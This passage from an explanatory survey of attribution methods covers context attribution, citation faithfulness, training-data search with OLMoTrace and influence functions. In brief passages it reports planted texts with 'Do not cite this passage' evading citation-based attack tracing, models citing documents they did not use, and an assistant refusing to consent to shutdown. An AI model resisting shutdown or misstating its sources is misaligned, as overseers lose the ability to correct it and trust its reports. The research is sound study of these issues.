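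With 20 random orders instead of five or ten, Shapley values were about as accurate as TracLLM but much slower. For stories averaging 18,000 words, computing them took 71 minutes per answer, compared with 11 for TracLLM. At 40,000 words, it took 18 times as long as TracLLM. TracLLM's 11 minutes is acceptable for investigating an attack but too slow for a search assistant that has to explain every answer.

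### Making leave-one-out cheap

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reduced the computation far more by accepting the limits of leave-one-out and combining several shortcuts. They targeted Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

The program stores the model's calculations for text that begins two prompts and reuses them. This made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast with almost no change in its results. Like MExGen, the program can also start with large units, here paragraphs, and split only the important ones. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences.

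The largest saving comes from using a smaller model from the same family to calculate how likely the large model's answer is after each deletion. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. With all the shortcuts combined, attribution ran over 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out and took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer.

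AttriBoT matched the large model's leave-one-out scores more closely than ContextCite did with the same amount of compute. This comparison favours AttriBoT, which was built to reproduce those scores. Two documents containing the same fact would still both get a score of zero, because removing one would leave the fact available in the other.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared all three methods on newer models. The results below, for questions that require several articles, show the drop in log-probability after removing the top-ranked part of the text, and the LDS. Higher is better for both.

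| Method | Llama 3 8B: drop | LDS | Qwen3 8B: drop | LDS | Qwen3 32B: drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 | 0.87 | 26.5 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3 | 0.76 | 92.2 | 0.85 | 27.0 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 0.81 | 25.8 | 0.73 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS with every model, and AttriBoT has the largest one-part drop with both Qwen models. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure resembles one of the methods, because the LDS tests random deletions like those ContextCite is fitted to, and the one-part drop removes a single part, as AttriBoT does.

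They therefore also measured whether the model still answered cybersecurity questions correctly when given only the top-ranked passages, and when given the documents without those passages. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3 32B, its top passage alone produced 86% of the accuracy gain from the documents, but removing that passage reduced the gain by only 25%, evidently because the remaining passages contained much of the same information.

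### When the model already knows the fact

If a model has parametric knowledge of a fact, it can still state the fact after the sentence containing it is deleted from the document, so that sentence may get a score of about zero. If no source explains a statement, this suggests that the statement came from parametric knowledge.

Scores may also be zero because the fact appears in many documents, as in the case of eight copies, or because the statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no source because the first, which stays in place during the test, already implies it. A careful user would therefore run the model without any documents and also find the sources of the earlier sentence.

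A passage may get a low attribution score because it is irrelevant or because the model has already learned what it says. Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could distinguish these cases. They trained three models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with three passages from that collection and three from another. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to be lower after this training.

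The researchers then converted the scores into guesses about which passages came from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, which is not meaningfully better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a demanding test, because the methods were not designed for it and a model can still use a passage it saw in training. But the result shows that a score near zero is not a good reason to discard a document.

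### Citations the model writes itself

Most users see citations rather than attribution scores. The model writes these citations along with the answer, which takes almost no extra computation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) mentions a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported only about half of search assistants' sentences. The assistants have changed a lot since then, so that figure is of little use for judging current ones.

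A citation implies that the document supports the statement and that it helped produce the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if it meets the first condition and faithful if it meets both. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is faithful if the model used the document. If the model answered from parametric knowledge and then looked for a supporting document, which the paper calls post-rationalisation, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the text is identical.

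One experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The experiment added short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", to other documents without any facts around them. When the model used the phrase again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

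These results suggest that matching words can be enough for a model to cite a document. They don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers designed the documents to attract false citations. They also don't show that the answers came from parametric knowledge, since the model may have used the original source and then cited the altered document as well.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run to the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, much depended on the repeated name "Uganda". The calculations at the answer,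 "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

When Van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, more than 90% of the missing citations returned and the answers barely changed. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering, at least in this model and for questions answered by one short fact.

Citations are also easy to manipulate. For one set of questions, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which passages had caused a wrong answer, and 88% of the passages it named contained planted text. The share fell to 50% after they added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts.

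### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

If a document and the model's parametric knowledge agree, deleting the document cannot show which one produced the answer. Abbas and colleagues made the two disagree by taking a number that appeared in both the answer and the documents, usually a year, and replacing it throughout the documents with a false one. They then asked the question again. A model that gives the false number used the documents, while one that gives the original number used parametric knowledge. For example, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false date of 1967 for the first iPhone. But it still dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 when every document gave 1952, and it cited three of those documents.

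| Model | Answers from parametric knowledge | How many of these had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited documents about as often when they ignored them as when they used them. Small details of the test had a large effect on the rates. An earlier version of the test left the documents' titles unchanged, so the correct year still appeared there. Correcting the titles lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate fell again, to 4.6%, when the false year was only two to five years off, because such a year is more plausible. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but also stated the original and disputed the source.

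The test therefore measures how often a model sticks to the answer it would give without documents when a document contradicts that answer. In ordinary use, documents mostly agree with the answer the model would give without them, so the share of answers that don't depend on the documents could be quite different. The largest model in the test had only 14 billion parameters. Users of a commercial search assistant cannot easily repeat the test, because they don't control the documents it retrieves.

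Abbas and colleagues then looked for ways to detect answers that came from parametric knowledge without changing the documents and querying the model again. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because no altered document agreed with the original number. A competent checker should have detected the contradiction, so the programs seem to have been insensitive to changed numbers.

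ContextCite also performed at chance, scoring 0.51 where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1. The best signals compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. They were still too unreliable for warning users, since more than half of the warnings would have been false for every model. These signals mainly show whether the model could already produce the number without the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could do so in 220 cases, but in 191 of them its answer followed the altered documents anyway.

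*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal calculations with and without the documents, and finds signs of earlier exposure to a text that are not visible in the model's output. The method can detect this exposure, but it does not establish which source a particular answer used.

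## Can the wording of an answer be found in the training data?

If no supplied document explains a sentence in the answer, the sentence may come from the training data. The most direct way to check is to search that data for the model's exact words. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first system to do this across a model's full training data while the user waits. The system works for OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the texts it trains them on. The training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, 99% of them from pretraining.

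### Five steps

OLMoTrace first finds every span of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A span can't begin or end in the middle of a word, run past the end of a sentence, or be part of a longer span that qualifies.

Most of these spans are everyday phrases, so the second step keeps only the long and unusual ones. The program multiplies together how common each token of span s is in the training data:

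$$u(s)=\prod_{t\in s}p(t)$$

It keeps the spans whose token frequencies have the lowest product, one span for every 20 tokens of the answer. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter span counts as more unusual. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this turned up less relevant documents.

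The third step retrieves up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more. The fourth merges overlapping spans and also merges excerpts from the same document. In the last step, the program ranks the documents against the user's question and the whole answer, using BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The user sees the spans highlighted in the answer, with the documents listed beside it.

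### Why one lookup is enough

The first step looks impossibly slow. An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and checking each against trillions of tokens would take far too long. OLMoTrace avoids this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the training data. Suppose the training data consists only of "the moon orbits the earth". A suffix is the text from some word to the end, and the program sorts the suffixes alphabetically:

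| Suffix | Position of its first word |
|---|---|
| earth | 5 |
| moon orbits the earth | 2 |
| orbits the earth | 3 |
| the earth | 4 |
| the moon orbits the earth | 1 |

The array stores only the positions: 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. Suppose the model writes "the moon is bright". Alphabetically, this belongs between the last two rows, "the earth" and "the moon orbits the earth". Sorting puts texts with the same beginning next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. The first shares one word with the answer and the second shares two, so the longest match is "the moon". This avoids separate searches for "the", "the moon" and "the moon is".

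The program repeats the lookup from each of the other words in the answer. Starting at "moon", it finds only "moon", which it discards because "the moon" already contains it. An answer of 458 tokens needs 458 lookups, which can run in parallel. Each lookup takes about 40 steps, even when the training data contains trillions of tokens, because every step halves the part of the list left to search.

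The index is large. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine that OLMoTrace uses, gives the index's size as 7 bytes per token, 2 for the text and 5 for the position. Liu and colleagues keep their index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, whose speed limits that of the search.

### Speed and relevance

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from their institute's use of OLMo. The answers averaged 458 tokens and took an average of 4.46 seconds each to trace.

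The researchers also measured how relevant the documents were, from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a direct match. For an early version of the system, a human expert gave the first document in each list an average of 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o gave the same documents 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73. The researchers then used GPT-4o to tune the system. GPT-4o gave the final version 1.82 and 1.50, but no human checked these ratings. The first document scored 2 or more in 63% of conversations. In the rest, it was off topic, too general or not informative enough to judge.

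### What a match shows

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or as evidence or a citation for it. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, a match establishes neither contribution nor corroboration. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, accordingly classes OLMoTrace as more of a retrieval tool than a data attribution method. Liu and colleagues do assume that documents with the same wording probably influenced the model, but they did not test this. Testing it would require other methods, such as influence functions, which estimate how much a training example changed the model.

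Despite its warning about evidence, the OLMoTrace paper also suggests using the tool to check facts. In its example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open web pages that contain the same words. The user still has to read the page and decide whether to trust it, because false statements can also have matches.

A match can also come from a text on a different topic. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the harm that people such as therapists can suffer from working with traumatised clients. The answer listed "similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found parts of this wording in documents about nicotine and caffeine, perfectionism and the mental health of doctors.

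Short matches may be coincidence. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the tracing procedure because they found that the public code for OLMoTrace did not include it. They took sentences that do not occur in the training data of three open models and searched that data for parts of them. The longest matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest overall was 49. They count a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens, a threshold they took from earlier work on extracting training data from models.

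Matches of that length are rare in text written from an ordinary prompt. When the models continued everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the results contained such a match. The share rose to between 9% and 14% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. With no prompt, it was 41% for OLMo 3 32B, which mostly reproduced code and coding exercises. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the rates for chatbots could differ.

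Even a long match often doesn't identify a single source. In OLMo 3's training data, the first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the kind of prompt. The model could have learned the passage from any or all of these copies.

### What exact matching misses

A search for exact words cannot find a paraphrase. If the training data contains "The Moon measures 3,475 km across" and the model writes "The lunar diameter is 3,475 kilometres", the two sentences share little more than the number. The lack of a match is therefore not a sign that the model invented something.

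Ruckdeschel and colleagues tried to fix this while keeping the suffix array. For the vicarious trauma answer, they had Claude Opus 4.6 split a paragraph into 11 claims. A language model then suggested related terms for each claim, such as "compassion fatigue", and their program looked for documents that contained certain pairs of terms. Two small models sorted the results by relevance. When the researchers added OLMoTrace's documents to these lists, the highest-ranked of them came 84th or 85th on average, and none came higher than 46th.

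This was a single answer, and the lists ranked documents against individual claims, whereas OLMoTrace ranks them against the whole conversation. The new method also made mistakes, such as placing a document about concussions among the top 20 for a claim about anxiety. At best, the documents it finds support the claim, which shows that the training data contained it but doesn't show that the model learned it from those documents.

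*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) can find matches even when individual words differ, as long as their meanings are similar. It searches trillions of tokens in about a tenth of a second. But it compares texts word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

Searching the training data for similar sentences won't find a fact that the model put together from separate documents. For example, one document may give the Moon's diameter and another the Earth's, and the model may write that the Moon is a little over a quarter as wide as the Earth. Neither source document contains that comparison.

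Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can also hide where an answer came from. Suppose one model learns the Moon's diameter from a NASA page and writes quiz questions that include it, and a developer uses those questions to train a second model. A search of the second model's training data finds the quiz questions, but the NASA page may appear only in the first model's data, which could belong to another company.

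### Training a model to name its source

A developer can train a model to report where its answer came from, instead of searching for the source afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models to cite individual pretraining documents, an approach they called source-aware training. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify the dataset instead. They argue that a model's behaviour usually comes from a dataset as a whole, and that developers mostly add or remove data one dataset at a time.

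Their method, DebugLM, gives each dataset a tag, a new token that occurs nowhere else. The model sees every training example in two forms. One is the ordinary question x and answer y. In the other, a debug marker d comes before the question, and the dataset's tag z comes after the answer. Training minimises the sum of two prediction errors, averaged over all examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}([y;z]\mid d,x)$$

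Here L_CE is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and β sets the weight of the second form. After training, the model answers normally, but also writes a tag if a developer adds the marker.

Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B with five datasets: profiles of fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge such as biological weapons. The table shows how often, on average across the five datasets, each method identified the right dataset for questions that were not in the training data.

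| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

Comparing words is nearly as accurate as DebugLM because the datasets differ so much. The classifier is slightly better, although it uses only the finished answer. The model may therefore produce a correct tag just by recognising a medical question, without having kept a record of where it learned the answer.

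Mo and colleagues reject this interpretation because DebugLM remained accurate when they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, while the other methods failed. But the other methods received only the letter, while DebugLM also received the question, whose topic could reveal which dataset it came from.

DebugLM can use finer tags, and it beat the other methods with 199 tags for individual fictional authors and with 14 for types of harmful content. On questions that required facts from two tagged texts, it gave both correct tags in over 99% of cases, but it had ten attempts and the scoring ignored wrong tags. The figure dropped to 82% when Llama almost always output its most likely token.

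After the training, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, and Qwen's fell from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models that had the same extra training without tags, so the tags may not have caused the drops.

A larger gap is that Llama and Qwen had already finished pretraining when the tags were introduced, so most of their training data had no tags. A developer could tag pretraining data too, but Mo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. Even then, a tag for an encyclopedia would not identify the article that gave the Moon's diameter.

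### When the training data is secret

Text matching requires a copy of the training data, and DebugLM requires control over the training. Outsiders have neither for most models, including many whose parameters anyone can download. One of these is Inkling, a 2026 model that Thinking Machines Lab trained on 45 trillion tokens. Its training data documentation has "almost nothing of interest in it", according to the software developer Simon Willison.

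Even published training data needs an index before people can search it. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index OLMo 3's pretraining data, and the index takes up 52 terabytes. Ruckdeschel and colleagues note that few high-performing models have open training data, and even fewer have an index.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form they must use is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for different amounts of detail depending on the source:

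| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with fewer for small companies |
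| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The model that generated it, or a description if that model is not on the market |

Such a summary is not enough to trace an answer. It might list a domain such as nasa.gov, but it would not show which pages the developer used. The form also offers only three ranges for the amount of text, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as OLMo 2, whose training data contains 4.6 trillion.

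The form's most useful entries are the links to public datasets, because an outsider could download one and search it for the wording of an answer. But developers often use only part of a dataset, and the form asks only for their general approach to selecting that part. A match might therefore be in a document the model never saw, and if the search finds nothing, the wording could still be in a private source.

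The European Commission deliberately left out individual works. It reasoned that the law requires only a summary and that developers have trade secrets to protect. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular website. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, will not check whether a model was trained on a specific work.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models must comply by August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, a missing summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

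Few developers complied quickly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, all from smaller developers, as well as a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss family of open models Apertus, scored 93% for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33%. The document's answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

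By 26 August 2026, many developers had still published little or no information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had already contacted those that had not published the form.

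## Which training documents made the model give an answer?

Text matching, as in OLMoTrace, can show that a training document contains the words of an answer, but not that the document had any effect on the model. The most direct test is to train a new model on the same data without that document and ask both models the same question, such as what the Moon's diameter is. If the new model gives "3,475 kilometres" a lower probability than the original model does, the document contributed to the answer.

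Nobody can do this for every document. The English part of C4, a public collection of web pages, contains 365 million passages, so a complete test would need 365 million training runs, and training a large model even once is expensive. The results would also be hard to interpret. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can differ, and the difference may be larger than the effect of one web page. If thousands of pages give the Moon's diameter, removing any one of them should change almost nothing, just as leave-one-out finds no source when two documents in a prompt contain the same fact.

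### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the result of retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks.

The derivation starts with the loss L(z, θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts a training document z. For a language model, the loss is the negative of the log-probability. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over all n documents. Now suppose document z gets a little extra weight ε:

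$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At the lowest point, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

This has to remain true as ε grows from zero. Differentiating with respect to ε therefore shows how the parameters move:

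$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the parameters. Removing z means setting its extra weight to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient for a question and its answer, q, gives the change in the loss on that answer:

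$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this number is positive, removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported it.

Suppose a model has only one parameter, its estimate of the Moon's diameter, and the loss on a document is half the squared difference between the estimate and the figure in the document. Three documents give 3,470, 3,470 and 3,485 kilometres, so training sets the estimate to their average, 3,475. Removing the third document would lower the estimate by 5 kilometres. The slope of the loss on that document is −10 and H is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 10/3, or about 3.3. The prediction is poor because the document is a third of the data. With a million documents, the error would be negligible.

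### The assumptions that neural networks violate

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. These assumptions hold for the one-parameter model. A neural network's loss has many low points, and where training ends up depends on where it started. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a low point. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions or be flat in others, and H may have no inverse. Researchers deal with this by adding a constant to H's diagonal, a step called damping.

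In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found five reasons why the formula often fails to predict the result of retraining a neural network. The first is that retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model. The second is damping, which holds the parameters close to their current values. The third is that if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even if no document is missing. The last two are errors in the calculation, which treats the effect as linear and solves the equations only approximately. For most networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the differences caused by the other three.

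Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would change if a document counted for less, while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples. But an author who wants to know what the model would be like if it had never seen her book needs the result of retraining without it, which influence functions may not predict.

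### Searching 160 billion tokens

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. This allowed the researchers, mostly at Anthropic, to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

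In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew say goodbye to its computer, Hal. Influence was generally spread over many texts. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts with even more influence.

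Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of it for a smaller model. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on English C4, which has 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they then scored all 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage z into a list of 65,536 numbers, does the same for the question and answer q, and compares the two lists:

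$$I(z,q)=\bar G(z)\cdot\bar G(q),\qquad \bar G(z)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

The calculation starts with the gradient ∇L(z). The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters during training, keeps a running estimate V of each parameter's typical squared slope. Dividing the gradient by √V prevents a few parameters with unusually steep slopes from dominating the result.

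P is a random projection that compresses billions of slopes into 65,536 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the slopes. This roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. The program does this once per passage and can reuse the results for any question. The stored results take up 87 terabytes.

R approximates the curvature that the Hessian describes. R^(−1/2) appears in both lists, so their product contains R⁻¹, which replaces H⁻¹ in the original formula. Chang and colleagues calculated R partly from the training passages but mostly from the test questions, to reduce the weight of whatever all the questions have in common. Otherwise, passages that merely resemble a template such as "is located in the following country" would rank too high. Finally, the program scales every list to the same overall size, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients.

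### Support and influence come apart

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. For support, they recorded the rank of the first passage that stated or implied the fact, as judged by another language model. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1, and the average over all facts is the mean reciprocal rank. For influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

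| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without R or scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact.

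The influence test suits TrackStar because the test's extra training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar picks passages whose gradients resemble that of the question and answer. The test also measures a passage's effect at the end of training, so a page that taught the model a fact early on may show little effect because the model has already learned it.

Many of the passages that TrackStar ranks highest for a fact never state it. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the top passage says that Gerlaw City "is named after Robert Gerlaw". For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a comment thanking someone for posting a song by the singer Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in the title. Neither text mentions Shumye's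 death, but both could help a model guess that someone with this first name died in Ethiopia's capital. Other results were irrelevant. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*.

Overall, 62% of the top-ten passages contained at least part of the answer. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, Chang and colleagues found that close to 40% of the top passages supported the fact and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. The top passages supported the fact more often in larger models and later in training, so the gap between influence and support may be smaller in today's much larger models.

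### Tracing wrong answers

A developer may want to trace a wrong answer to the training passage that caused it. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions that the model had got wrong and searched for passages that influenced each wrong answer. For 28.5% of the questions, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer.

Many of the answers marked wrong were right, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the training data was full of errors. The model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the answer key listed only "comedian". It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the key had Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

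Only 7.1% of the top passages supported the model's answer, and far more were partial matches. For example, the model said "Présent" was in English instead of French, and one of the top passages for that answer repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" several times. Most of the wrong answers therefore look like guesses based on loose associations. Developers could not prevent them by deleting a false page, because in most cases there may not be one.

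### Training with and without the evidence

Chang and colleagues could not check which passages the model had learned a fact from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made this possible by controlling the training data. They removed the sentences that should teach a model a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full data and another on the rest. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each item came from the removed set.

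The models used the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers compared three measures of influence: TrackStar, K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC) and plain similarity between gradients. They ranked sentences by their influence on a correct statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus their influence on a wrong one, such as "Paris is in Germany". The table shows the best result for the largest models.

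| What the model had learned | Top-ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

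Influence functions did much better than chance, since the removed sentences were usually a small part of the data. But for facts, at least 65% of the top sentences did not contain both names that the fact connects. Keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself". It did worse than influence functions on facts, partly because subtracting the score for the wrong statement leaves little to search for except the answer's name. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences for the correct statement alone.

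With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned just one of the two names, for example Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," had no finite verb, which points to a flaw in the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling step, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence.

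### Does a fact have a source?

Removing the sentences that support a fact had surprisingly little effect on the models' overall accuracy. For facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the other model. By comparison, accuracy on sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

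The small drop for facts is the net result of larger losses and gains. The full Wikipedia model answered about 660 of the 3,221 test facts correctly. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong but correctly answered about 160 that the full model had got wrong. These gains are possible because the model chooses each answer from a list. If the training data rarely mentions Warsaw, for instance, the model is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic and may choose Prague instead.

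That still leaves about 400 facts that the model got right even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find containing both names. They had also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Their search may have missed some unusual forms of the names. The model may also have guessed some answers from the remaining clues, as someone might guess that a person with a Polish surname was born in Warsaw.

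A correct answer can depend on pages that state the fact, pages that mention only one of the names in it, and pages that state the same relation between other things. If one kind is missing, the others may be enough. It is therefore misleading to think of a model's knowledge as a list of facts, each with its own source.

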